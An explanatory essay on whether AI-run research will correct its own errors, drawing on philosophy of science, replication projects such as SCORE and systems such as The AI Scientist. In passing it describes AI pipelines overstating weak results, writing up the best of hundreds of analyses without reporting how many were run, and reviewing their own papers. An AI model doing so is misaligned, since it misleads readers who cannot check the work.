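# Will AI-assisted research correct its own errors? What the study of science suggests

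## What self-correction is, and what it means to trust a process

Self-correction is the tendency of a research community to find its errors, acknowledge them and stop relying on them. Many people regard it as a hallmark of science, and it is much of the usual reason to believe published results one cannot check. Metascientists, who study empirically how researchers do, publish and correct their work, have found that self-correction is slower and less consistent than its reputation suggests. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, writing and checking, and what is true of self-correction among human scientists may not be true of them.

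Suppose a doctor reads a paper reporting that an existing drug stops scarring in liver cells. An AI system chose the drug, analysed the measurements, drew the figures and drafted the text, and another AI system reviewed the draft. The doctor cannot repeat the experiment or follow the code, and has only ten minutes. Should the process behind the paper count as a reason to believe it? If humans had written the paper, most readers would say yes without much thought, just as almost all patients take prescribed tablets without looking at the trial data.

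### Trusting a process

Process-based trust means believing a result because of how others produced and checked it, without checking it oneself. Researchers who use AI tools often check the results themselves instead. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a study whose participants talked through their thinking as they worked, 11 of 15 found that they had to keep re-establishing trust by checking the tools' output against their own expertise. A specialist can do this, but a doctor without that expertise can't.

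Another option is to rely on the author's record, much as one hires a plumber on a friend's recommendation. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes makes this comparison in *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from a 2019 book, and adds that a scientist's history of error or exaggeration is a fair reason for scepticism. An AI author's record is harder to interpret, because one product name may cover several versions of a model, and the result also depends on the software around the model and the person who set it running. Even with human experts, laypeople have difficulty knowing which ones to trust, and Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats this as a philosophical problem.

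An older theory of Goldman's suggests how a process could justify trust when a personal record cannot. According to process reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces to a 1979 paper, a belief is justified if the process that caused it yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman left the required proportion vague, though it must be well above half. A belief reasoned from earlier beliefs is justified only if those beliefs were already justified, so even a faultless synthesis of bad studies doesn't justify its conclusions. The theory originally covered only processes within one person's mind, but Sanford Goldberg later extended it to testimony. On his account, a listener may assess a report properly and still end up with an unjustified belief because the speaker's own belief was unjustified. Journal readers depend on researchers in the same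 way.

Reliabilism has a well-known difficulty called the generality problem. Any belief comes from many processes at once, depending on how finely one describes them. Our doctor's belief comes from reading a scientific paper, from reading a paper in cell biology, and from reading a paper in cell biology that one AI system wrote and another reviewed. Each of these processes has its own proportion of true beliefs, so someone who uses the broadest description may assume a reliability that the narrowest process lacks. Reliability also changes over time. The encyclopedia's example is weather forecasts, which are better than they were twenty years ago, so it is unclear which years to count. For AI systems the equivalent interval is more like one year, so a measured error rate is soon out of date.

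Oreskes gives a more concrete answer. She argues that scientists deserve trust because they engage with the world over long periods, and because they vet one another's claims through institutions that stop any one person's preferences from dominating. She counts peer review, conference discussion and academic tenure among those institutions, and holds that a diverse community vets better. Both reasons leave room for doubt about AI-run research. A system that only reads and rewrites the literature does not engage with anything new. And if a handful of models write and review most papers, there are fewer separate judgements. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the papers accepted at that 2025 conference, which required an AI first author on every paper.

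Some philosophers would object that "trust" is the wrong word. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the view that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and manage this by trusting people who can answer for what they did. On this view, scientists can rely on an instrument but cannot trust it. That has been harmless because somebody understood each instrument, but nobody understands an opaque AI model, not even its developers. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek have argued that a good history of tests and validation still justifies relying on opaque computations. Koskinen grants that this describes current practice well but replies that it leaves out responsibility. Reliability seems to be what matters to the doctor, who wants to know whether the drug works, so the objection can look fussy. It has more force when a result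 turns out to be wrong, because someone then has to take responsibility for the error.

### Detection, acknowledgement, propagation

Correction takes three steps. Someone detects the error, someone acknowledges it publicly, and the correction reaches the works that relied on the faulty one. Any of these can fail while the others succeed.

A nineteenth-century case illustrates all three. Hu, who directs research integrity work at the publisher Taylor & Francis, retells it in *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026). The chemist Justus von Liebig taught that protein powers muscular work, and in 1865 he began selling a meat extract on that basis. The same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet, measured the energy they used and the nitrogen they excreted, and found that fats and carbohydrates had fuelled the climb. Detection was quick, but Liebig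 never acknowledged the error. He attacked the critics instead of revising the theory, and the doctrine went on shaping research and diets for decades.

When researchers don't acknowledge a problem with their work, the failure is usually invisible because they say nothing. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* collected statements from 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, and also surveyed researchers across disciplines. Such losses of confidence were surprisingly common, and they rarely enter the public record.

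Corrections can fail to spread even after a scandal. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes describe an influential safety review of the weedkiller glyphosate. Court documents revealed that employees of Monsanto, which made the weedkiller, had ghostwritten the review, but papers, policy documents and Wikipedia pages continued to draw on it. Even papers that journals formally withdraw can keep gathering approving citations for years.

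None of the three steps happens by itself. *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* says plainly that somebody has to correct the record. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) accepts that science eventually corrects itself but objects to the delay, because researchers don't systematically confirm or refute published effects. Whether we should expect them to start depends on what correcting the record requires them to give up and who benefits from it.

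### The mechanisms

In peer review, independent experts, usually anonymous, read a manuscript before publication and advise an editor whether to publish it. They generally judge the text and do not rerun the work.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) set the definitions of reproduction and replication that many now follow. Reproduction uses the original data, code and methods to check whether they give the same numbers. Replication tests the same scientific question with newly collected data. A result can reproduce but fail to replicate, because a coding error or a fluke in a small sample will reappear whenever the same data and code are used. *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* treats replication as the main mechanism of self-correction, but replication takes time and money. It also has to stay close to the original study. *Scientific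 Utopia* warns that when researchers change the design on purpose, they tend to count a success as support for the first finding and dismiss a failure as a test of something else.

Published criticism covers letters, commentaries, reanalyses and the work of volunteers who look for manipulated images and impossible statistics. It is often much cheaper than replication. *Correction notices in psychology* mentions reanalysis of shared data and programs such as statcheck, which recalculates reported test results. Retraction, a journal's public withdrawal of a paper it has published, acknowledges a fault only after someone else has found it.

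Failure in later use can expose an error without anyone looking for it. Other people build on a claim and their work fails, or the claim conflicts with their own findings. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* calls it a "saving grace" that contradictions pile up around a false claim a field has accepted until the field has to re-examine it, by which time a negative result has become interesting.

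Formal proof is used in mathematics and parts of computer science. The proof is written in a language that a program such as Lean can check step by step, and the check is equally reliable whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove.

### An AI research pipeline, stage by stage

An AI research pipeline is a workflow in which AI systems do some or all of the reading, experiments, analysis, writing and review. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides research into eight stages: idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, tables and figures, writing, peer review, rebuttal and revision, and dissemination. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, takes a project from the idea to a review of its own paper (Lu, Lu and colleagues,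 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*).

The system first proposes research directions within a given subfield, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. It searches a database of academic papers and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work. None of the mechanisms above checks this stage directly, but this is where the system should pick up corrections to earlier work. If it treats a retracted paper as valid, propagation has failed, and the new study starts from the old error.

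Next the system writes code, runs experiments and takes notes after each one. In its more open-ended mode, it tries many versions of the code and carries the best performer into the next round. Reproduction can catch some errors at this stage, provided that the system records the provenance of each number, meaning the data, code and run that produced it. But Kong and colleagues point out that generated code may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, and rerunning it will return the same wrong answer. The winning version may also have won partly by luck, and rerunning it doesn't correct for that. Catching these problems takes replication on fresh data or a critic who reads the code.

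In the laboratory sciences, this stage requires physical experiments. Robin, a system for finding drug treatments, proposes hypotheses and analyses results, while people do the bench work in between, according to Lab Manager's *How Agent-Based AI Is Reshaping Scientific Discovery Workflows*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example close to the doctor's paper. Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two existing drugs to try against liver fibrosis, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the system's choices blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's helped. The comparison covered only five drugs, and the company is reporting on its own product. Still, the evidence comes from the cells, so accepting the result doesn't require trusting the system's reasoning. Google DeepMind expects such tests to become the bottleneck, since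 AI makes hypotheses easy to produce but does little to speed up a cell culture. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because formal proof can replace the experiment.

The AI Scientist then drafts the paper section by section from its notes and plots, and looks for citations over 20 rounds, writing a justification for each. The draft can overstate a weak result. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes how this may happen when a researcher works with a chatbot. The researcher offers a tentative premise, the AI elaborates on it, and the elaboration goes into the next prompt as if it were established. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) observes that failures often stay hidden once they are part of a workflow that looks coherent. Peer reviewers see only the finished text, so at this stage too, it matters more to know where each claim came from than how well it is written.

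The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer that generates five reviews and a summary verdict. A pipeline that certifies its own papers risks the circular reasoning that philosophers illustrate with the example of Roxanne. She believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, notes each time that the gauge agrees with her belief about the tank, and concludes that the gauge is accurate. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing the automated reviewer with human decisions at past conferences, though human reviewers are also fallible. They also sent three papers to human reviewers at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

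Interpreting "passed peer review" in that case raises the generality problem again. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and the team itself judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns that scientists have a history of taking such marks of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't fit.

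After review, authors can acknowledge errors as they revise the paper for publication, although Kong and colleagues note that authors may promise reviewers changes and never make them. Once the paper is published, errors can still be exposed or corrected through published criticism, replication, retraction and failure in later use. By then AI tools may have turned the paper into slides, videos and summaries, and a retraction notice on the original does not automatically reach them.

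### Assisting an author and running the study

"AI-generated research" can mean anything from a human study with AI-polished prose to a study done entirely by AI. Bianchi and colleagues asked authors at Agents4Science to grade the AI contribution on four levels (under 5%, up to half, more than half, and 95% or over), separately for the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis and the writing. Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3% were graded at the top level for every stage, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. People contributed more to the hypotheses and designs than to the analysis and writing. These grades are self-reported and come from a venue that asked for AI-led work, so they are weak evidence about research in general. Grading each stage separately is still useful, because an error in the analysis needs a different check from an error in the hypothesis.

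Even research at the top level can involve human work that is hard to see. No one altered the three workshop papers from The AI Scientist, but people selected the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues say that the same papers would have appeared without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost. That is true, but Goldman's test is hard to apply here because the proportion of sound results also depends on the papers that nobody submitted.

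The difference between AI assistance and autonomy matters most for acknowledging errors. A human author who used AI can still come to doubt a result, remember which shortcut was responsible and say so, as the 13 psychologists did. When AI has run the whole study, there may be no one who remembers how it was done, so people have to rely on the records. *AutoResearch AI* asks for traceable evidence, intermediate states that others can recover, and a clear distinction between what the model inferred, what its tools returned and what a person changed. Without these, a critic may be able to show that the conclusion is false but be unable to find out which step went wrong, or which other papers from the same pipeline share the fault.

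## Theory: when a research community should be expected to correct its errors

Philosophers argued that science corrects itself long before anyone measured whether it does. The best-known version comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who also worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years. Peirce understood induction as the experimental testing of theories. He admitted that its conclusions may be wrong at any given stage, but justified it by arguing that further use of the same method must reveal the error. Mayo (2005) defends this idea with modern statistics in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*.

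### Why inquiry might correct itself

On Mayo's reading, researchers correct errors through severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Suppose a trial finds more cancer among women on hormone replacement therapy, and the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large no more than one time in twenty. The finding may still be a fluke, but if so, researchers who keep repeating the trial will find out, because repeats will seldom reach significance, and two in a row will do so only about once in 400 attempts.

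Peirce contrasted this with what he called the "pooh-pooh argument", which accepts a claim because nobody has shown it to be false. He thought it was about the weakest inference he could tolerate. Much everyday trust in journals rests on this argument, as when a reader trusts a paper because it came out six years ago and nobody has complained. The lack of complaints is evidence that the paper is right only if someone would probably have noticed an error, and for many papers nobody has checked.

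Severity also depends on how researchers arrived at the hypothesis. Peirce required them to sample at random, and to decide what they are testing before they look at the data. Mayo calculates that if researchers look through 20 possible benefits of the therapy and test only the most impressive one on the same data, the chance of a spurious significant result is about 64%, not 5%. An AI system that runs hundreds of analyses overnight and writes up the best one makes this mistake on a larger scale, unless it reports how many it ran.

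Peirce also held that induction can correct its own data. Anyone building a mortality table from a census notices that far more men give their age as 21 than as 20, although people otherwise favour round numbers. Some younger men evidently claim to be 21, and a statistician can estimate how many and adjust the table. Peirce thought mathematics corrected itself more slowly because it had no comparable tools for finding flaws, though he granted that everyone agrees quickly once somebody suspects one. Proof checkers such as Lean are now tools of that kind.

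Karl Popper, who put refutation at the centre of scientific method, agreed about testing but claimed much less for it. He held that scientists propose conjectures and try to refute them. A conjecture that survives has a good record so far, but Popper denied that this record is evidence of its truth or reliability, and he would not vouch for the method's reliability either. He did insist that results be repeatable, and Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, quotes his view that occurrences nobody can reproduce have no significance for science. Popper explains how a community can get rid of errors, but he gives our doctor little reason to rely on the conjectures that survive. Process-based trust needs something closer to Peirce's claim that passing a severe test counts in a result's favour.

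The sociologist Robert Merton looked for the source of self-correction more in the scientific community than in the logic of science. In 1942 he described organised scepticism as one of the norms of science, under which scientists withhold belief in a claim until the community has examined it by shared empirical and logical standards, whoever made it. This doesn't require each scientist to be open-minded. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* observes that individuals often cling to their earlier findings, but Merton's arrangement can still work as long as other people question those findings.

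### Where the argument falls short

Mayo quotes Nicholas Rescher's verdict that even sympathetic commentators had criticised no part of Peirce's philosophy of science more severely than his self-corrective thesis. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, places Peirce in a nineteenth-century tradition of thought about method. In Laudan's view, the thesis was trivialised when self-correction was claimed for science as a whole but shown only for the estimation of quantities. A bigger sample of beans from a sack will give a closer estimate of the proportion that are black. But refuting a theory doesn't supply a better one, and neither does more sampling. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, cites Malcolm Rutherford's point that Peirce promised correction only in the indefinite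 long run, which doesn't help people who have to act soon.

Mayo answers that critics have misunderstood the long run. If a person steps on ten well-calibrated scales and none shows a change, they can conclude that their weight has hardly changed, whatever an eleventh would read, because ten good scales would rarely all miss a real gain. The inference would fail if all ten scales came from the same faulty batch. Mayo's answer seems good, and the doctor needs only a modest kind of self-correction, which is to detect a false claim and stop relying on it. That requires neither of the two theses Laudan distinguished. The strong thesis is that science has a method for finding theories closer to the truth, and the weaker one is that science can tell whether a proposed alternative is closer to the truth than the theory it has refuted. But on Mayo's account, self-correction depends on whether researchers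 actually carry out severe tests.

Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argues that research communities often fail to correct their errors. He measures a field's credibility by the proportion of its results that are correct, and sees no guarantee that this proportion will rise steadily. Phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull, dominated neuropsychology in the nineteenth century, and its practitioners must have felt quite secure in it. Working aeroplanes and computers don't prove that credibility is rising, since wrong results can multiply faster than correct ones.

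For psychology the arithmetic is bleak. Take 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If studies have a 35% chance of detecting a real effect, they will confirm 35 of the true ones. At the 5% significance level, they will also seem to confirm 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of the 80 positive findings, or 56%, are wrong. Harold Pashler and Christine Harris made this estimate, and Ioannidis combined it with evidence on how seldom psychologists replicate anything:

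| Original finding | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Optimal: at most 1% | False nonreplication: well under 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Wrong | Self-correcting: at most 1% | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

The figures in the last column are rough. Ioannidis says that unchallenged fallacies could make up 30% to 95% of findings, depending on the subfield and the amount of bias. The rarity of replication is better established. A search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900 counted 1.07% of papers as replications, and entirely different investigators carried out only 47% of those, or about one paper in 200.

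Romero blames the priority rule for how few researchers check one another's work. Under this rule, which Merton himself documented in 1957, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the prestige, and those who come second get little or nothing. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have defended this reward system because it spreads researchers across rival projects instead of crowding them all into the most promising one. Romero replies that society benefits only if the winning result is real, and journals award priority without finding out whether it is, since peer review can show at most that a study ought to replicate.

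Daryl Bem's 2011 paper on extrasensory perception shows what can follow. Bem reversed the usual order of a memory experiment and reported that people recalled words better if they practised them after the test. The paper reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in all, and it was accepted after review by two editors and four reviewers. Stuart Ritchie and colleagues then tried to replicate the memory result in three laboratories and failed. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it did not accept direct replications, and a second journal did the same. The first journal eventually published another team's negative results, in a paper that also pooled other researchers' replication attempts.

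Researchers have little incentive to replicate studies even without such policies. A successful replication isn't new, and a failed one is hard to publish because a null result rarely proves that there is no effect. Ioannidis notes an exception, the Proteus phenomenon, in which refutations become attractive because the original claim has drawn a lot of attention and refuting it is quick and easy. Most psychology experiments are too laborious for this to happen. If AI makes more refutations quick, the phenomenon could become common, at least for claims that anyone can test with existing data and code.

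Better statistics alone would not ensure that a research community corrects its errors. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, Romero (2016) simulated communities of scientists who replicate studies and pool the results. Whether the same statistical methods led a community to the correct estimate depended on its social structure. Romero concludes that self-correction depends on both methods of inference and social structures, so Peirce and Merton each described only part of it.

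### Four conditions

These arguments suggest that we should expect a community to correct an error if four conditions hold: someone can test the claim, has something to gain by testing it, is independent of the author, and can get others to consider the result. One missing condition can be enough to leave an error uncorrected. Ritchie's team could test Bem's claim and had no stake in it, but the journal that had published the claim would not publish their result. If each condition held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 41%.

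Vazire and Holcombe (2021), in *Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?*, propose judging a field by conditions that outsiders can observe. They find the usual mechanisms, journal peer review and institutional committees, inadequate, and look instead for transparency and critical appraisal. Vazire (2020) gives the reasoning in *Towards a More Self-Correcting Science*, arguing that researchers should give critics everything they need to challenge the work, and that the community should reward scepticism more than eminence. Transparency makes testing possible, but someone still has to do the testing, for example by opening and checking archived code.

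AI changes some of these conditions more than others. It makes some claims much cheaper to test, and an AI checker has no career to protect, though someone must still decide to run it and pay for it. Romero has similarly proposed a separate profession of human confirmation researchers whose advancement doesn't depend on getting positive results.

By making papers easier to write, AI may also weaken the rewards for checking them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and judging by superficial signs of merit. If *y* is the share of superficial reviews, an author's advantage from work designed to get accepted is α + β*y*, which rises as careful reviewing gets rarer. If *x* is the share of authors doing such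 work, a reviewer's advantage from a superficial review is γ + κ*x*, which rises with *x* because easily written papers add to the workload.

Suppose that α and γ are negative, so that exploration and careful checking are the better choices when everyone else makes them, but that α + β and γ + κ are positive, so that they are the worse choices when hardly anyone does. The community has two stable states under the same rules, one good and one bad. With α = −1 and β = 2, for example, acceptance-oriented work becomes the better choice once more than half of reviews are superficial. In the bad state, neither side gains by reforming alone. Partial reform may therefore fail, but temporary support for careful reviewing can have a lasting effect if it moves the community past the boundary between the two states. The model shows how checking could decline without anyone wanting it to, though Liu and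 colleagues use illustrative numbers and do not predict what any real conference will do.

### When growth outruns correction

Even a community that meets all four conditions may fall behind in checking papers. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort needed to produce a plausible paper used to filter out many bad ones, and that AI has reduced this effort much more than the effort of checking papers. Filtering works only while the total effort of checking papers stays within the community's capacity.

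A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how growth and correction interact. Suppose that a constant proportion of new papers are false, that output grows at a rate *g* a year, and that the community corrects false papers at a rate *c* a year, so that with *c* = 0.05 it deals with about 5% of the remaining ones annually. Let *F* be the number of false papers that now appear in a year. Once growth is steady, the stock of uncorrected false papers, *U*, also grows at rate *g*. Its yearly increase *gU* equals the new arrivals minus the corrections, *F* − *cU*, so *U* = *F*/(*g* + *c*). The total number of false papers ever published, *T*, grows at the same rate with nothing subtracted, so *gT* = *F* and *T* = *F*/*g*. Dividing gives the share still uncorrected:

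*U*/*T* = *g*/(*g* + *c*)

With *g* and *c* both at 0.05, the share is 50%. If output doubles every two years, *g* is about 0.35, and with *c* still at 0.05 the share settles at about 87%. If *c* also rises to 0.35, the share returns to 50%. If the slow-growing literature switched to fast growth while *c* stayed at 0.05, the share would rise gradually, to about 60% after five years and 78% after ten.

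The figure rises to 87% because a fast-growing literature consists mostly of recent papers, which critics haven't had time to reach. A false paper still waits 20 years for its correction on average, however fast output grows. Readers could partly protect themselves by relying on older work, but they often want the newest results.

The model is too optimistic in holding *c* at 0.05 while the literature doubles every two years, because the number of corrections would also have to double every two years. If corrections depend on a fixed number of human critics, the share of false papers left uncorrected approaches 100%. The model is also too pessimistic in ignoring the possibility that AI makes fewer mistakes than people. If 20% of papers are false, uncorrected false papers make up 10% of everything published in the slow case and about 17% in the fast one. Cutting the proportion of false papers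 to about 11% would bring the fast case back to 10%.

AI could also raise *c*, but only if it speeds up whichever step is holding correction back. A program that detects an error within a day adds little if the journal takes three years to act and readers never see the notice.

### Checkers who share a blind spot

Knowing how many checkers approved a paper is of little use without knowing whether they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose five checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of errors get past all five. Now suppose instead that all five miss the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each checker still misses 30% of errors overall, but about 20% now get past all five, and about 20% would still get past fifty checkers of the same kind.

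Testing the checkers one at a time can't reveal whether they share the blind spot, because each would get the same score either way. Suppose that one paper in five contains a serious error and that the checkers never raise a false alarm. A paper that passes all five checkers then has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of containing such an error if the checkers are independent, and about a 1 in 21 chance if they share the blind spot. Adding one checker of a different kind helps more than adding any number of copies. If the new checker also misses 30% of errors but doesn't have the blind spot, the joint miss rate drops from 20% to 6%.

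*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that self-correction requires the people who produce results and the people who check them to have different equipment, training and institutional incentives, and that AI pipelines remove this independence. In a closed-loop pipeline, AI agents handle every stage from hypothesis to validation, and they share the same foundation models and training data. A bias introduced at the start therefore meets no outside check, and if a similar AI repeats the work and agrees, that is not independent confirmation. Developers also retrain models as new results accumulate, so a flawed finding can influence the hypotheses that the next generation of models produces.

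Human researchers share a great deal too. People in the same field learn the same methods from much the same books and compete for the same jobs. Romero points out that if an original team and its replicators have instruments with the same miscalibration, a false result will replicate. Ioannidis suspects that perpetuated fallacies are the most common outcome of replication in several areas of psychology, partly because researchers often repeat their own work or believe in the theory they are testing. Bem's reviewers were separate people, but they applied standards that most of their field accepted.

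Jeannot's statement that errors in human research are largely uncorrelated is therefore too generous. Jeannot acknowledges that psychology and medicine had shared assumptions, but says these eventually met "the resistance of reality" and independent replication. AI may weaken both correctives, because people can replicate only a fraction of its output and other AI systems may not be independent enough to replicate the rest.

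The comparison then depends on how large the shared blind spot is in each case. Theory can't settle that, but for AI models, researchers can measure how often errors coincide. It is reasonable to expect a larger blind spot when a single model does everything, because human fields contain rivals who enjoy proving each other wrong and newcomers who trained elsewhere, and copies of one model do not differ in these ways. On the other hand, Jeannot counts freedom from the confirmation biases of human communities among AI's advantages. If that is even partly right, AI systems and people have different blind spots, and each could catch errors that the other misses in its own papers. The case against closed loops is much weaker when applied to pipelines that mix the two.

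Independence can also come from something outside any human or artificial mind. Peirce wanted a method that determines our beliefs "by nothing human, but by some external permanency" (quoted in Indiana University's *Method of Science for Fixation of Belief (Disciplined Inquiry)*). Jeannot likewise regards contact with nature as the ultimate check, and fears that automation makes this contact less direct. In the doctor's example, the liver cells' response can show that the model was wrong about the drug it chose. But if the same model also classifies the images for scarring and excludes samples as contaminated, its errors can still affect the result after the cells have responded.

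## Replication projects, and what happened after findings failed

Ioannidis's 2012 figures for psychology were rough estimates because psychologists had replicated so few of their findings. Since then, large teams have tested dozens of published findings on new data and counted how many held up. By design, these teams have most of what a community needs to correct an error, because they can test a claim, want to test it, and seldom have a stake in the answer. Several studies of citations have examined whether other researchers then take notice of the results.

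### What the projects found

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 contributors, ran the first large project. Its 2015 paper appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science*. The group chose studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals, obtained the original materials where it could, and, before collecting data, asked the original authors to comment on each plan. Of the 100 original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The replications' effects were half as large on average.

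The economist Colin Camerer led two similar projects. In one, 61% of 18 economics experiments replicated, and in the other, 62% of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* did. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) notes that the effects that replicated were about 75% of their original size, while those that failed were close to zero.

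Biologists have fared no better. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Many of the original papers left out basic information. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could find public data for calculating effect sizes and planning sample sizes for only 4 of the 193 experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median positive effect in the completed experiments was 85% smaller than in the originals. In the New York Times's summary (2026), fewer than half of the results held up.

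Those cancer papers were prominent. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which first released its results in 2025, instead sampled laboratory experiments from papers by researchers based in Brazil (*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 2026). Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs*. Our doctor's liver paper resembles the work in these two projects more than it resembles psychology, though neither project gives an error rate for liver research.

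The largest replication project so far is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers, some of whom also tested whether experts and machines could predict which findings would replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The teams drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but could attempt only those that someone had the skills, money and interest to replicate, so the final sample is not fully random. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance.

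Counted by paper, 49% of the findings replicated, 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that is associated with the other, so at the median that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

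| Project | Replications completed | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 100 studies | 36% |
| Laboratory economics (2016) | 18 studies | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 studies | 62% |
| Cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | Fewer than half |
| Brazilian biomedicine (2025) | Experiments from papers by Brazil-based authors | 15% to 45%, by criterion |
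| SCORE, social and behavioural sciences (2026) | 164 papers | 49% |

For the psychology, economics, social science and SCORE rows, "replicated" means that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of replication to SCORE and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original data with the new data, which gives weight to results that journals may have published because they were positive. The lowest comes from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. By that standard, a replication that confirms an effect but finds it to be much smaller counts as a failure.

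### What a failed replication means

A failed replication doesn't by itself show that the original claim was false, partly because researchers usually plan a replication around the published effect, which may exaggerate a real one. In SCORE, the median sample was 206 in the original studies and 545 in the replications. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of 206 people has only about a 30% chance of a significant result, which requires a measured correlation of about 0.14 or more. A journal that prefers significant results will therefore publish an inflated estimate. If the published correlation is 0.25, a replication with 545 people looks almost certain to succeed, but with a true correlation of 0.10 its chance is about 65%.

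About a third of such replications would fail even though the effect exists. A reader who initially thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero should still put the chance of a real effect at about one in four after one failed replication. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations based on the SCORE data, finding that at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle whether an effect exists. Combining each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original study gave significant effects in 59% to 81% of cases, but the estimated sizes were much closer to the replication's than to the original's. Many of the original claims may therefore be right that an effect exists but badly wrong about its size.

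The two studies may also differ in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues ask how to replicate a 2009 American study that showed participants President Obama. A present-day team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, which the original paper may never have specified.

Replicators also make mistakes, and these can go uncorrected. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* describes cases from the 2015 psychology project in which the original authors found something wrong with the replication data. Their responses sit beside the replication reports online, but nobody has changed the status of those studies from "failed" to "invalid" or "inconclusive". Such cases probably don't explain most of the failures, however. In a later project, teams repeated ten of the disputed replications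 with protocols that experts had reviewed and improved, and the findings mostly failed again. The Center for Open Science states the conclusion in the title *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well*.

A finding that replicates can still be wrong, because both studies may use the same faulty measure or overlook the same alternative explanation. A low replication rate is also not always a bad sign. Tyner and colleagues point out that exploratory research should take risks and will follow many false leads. They regard overconfidence as the real problem. Overconfidence depends on how readers respond when a finding fails.

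### Whether the literature responded

If researchers took failed replications seriously, they would cite the original findings less, or at least mention the failure when they cited them. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, checked for both in citations of 98 articles from the 2015 psychology project. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced citations by only 5% to 9%, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

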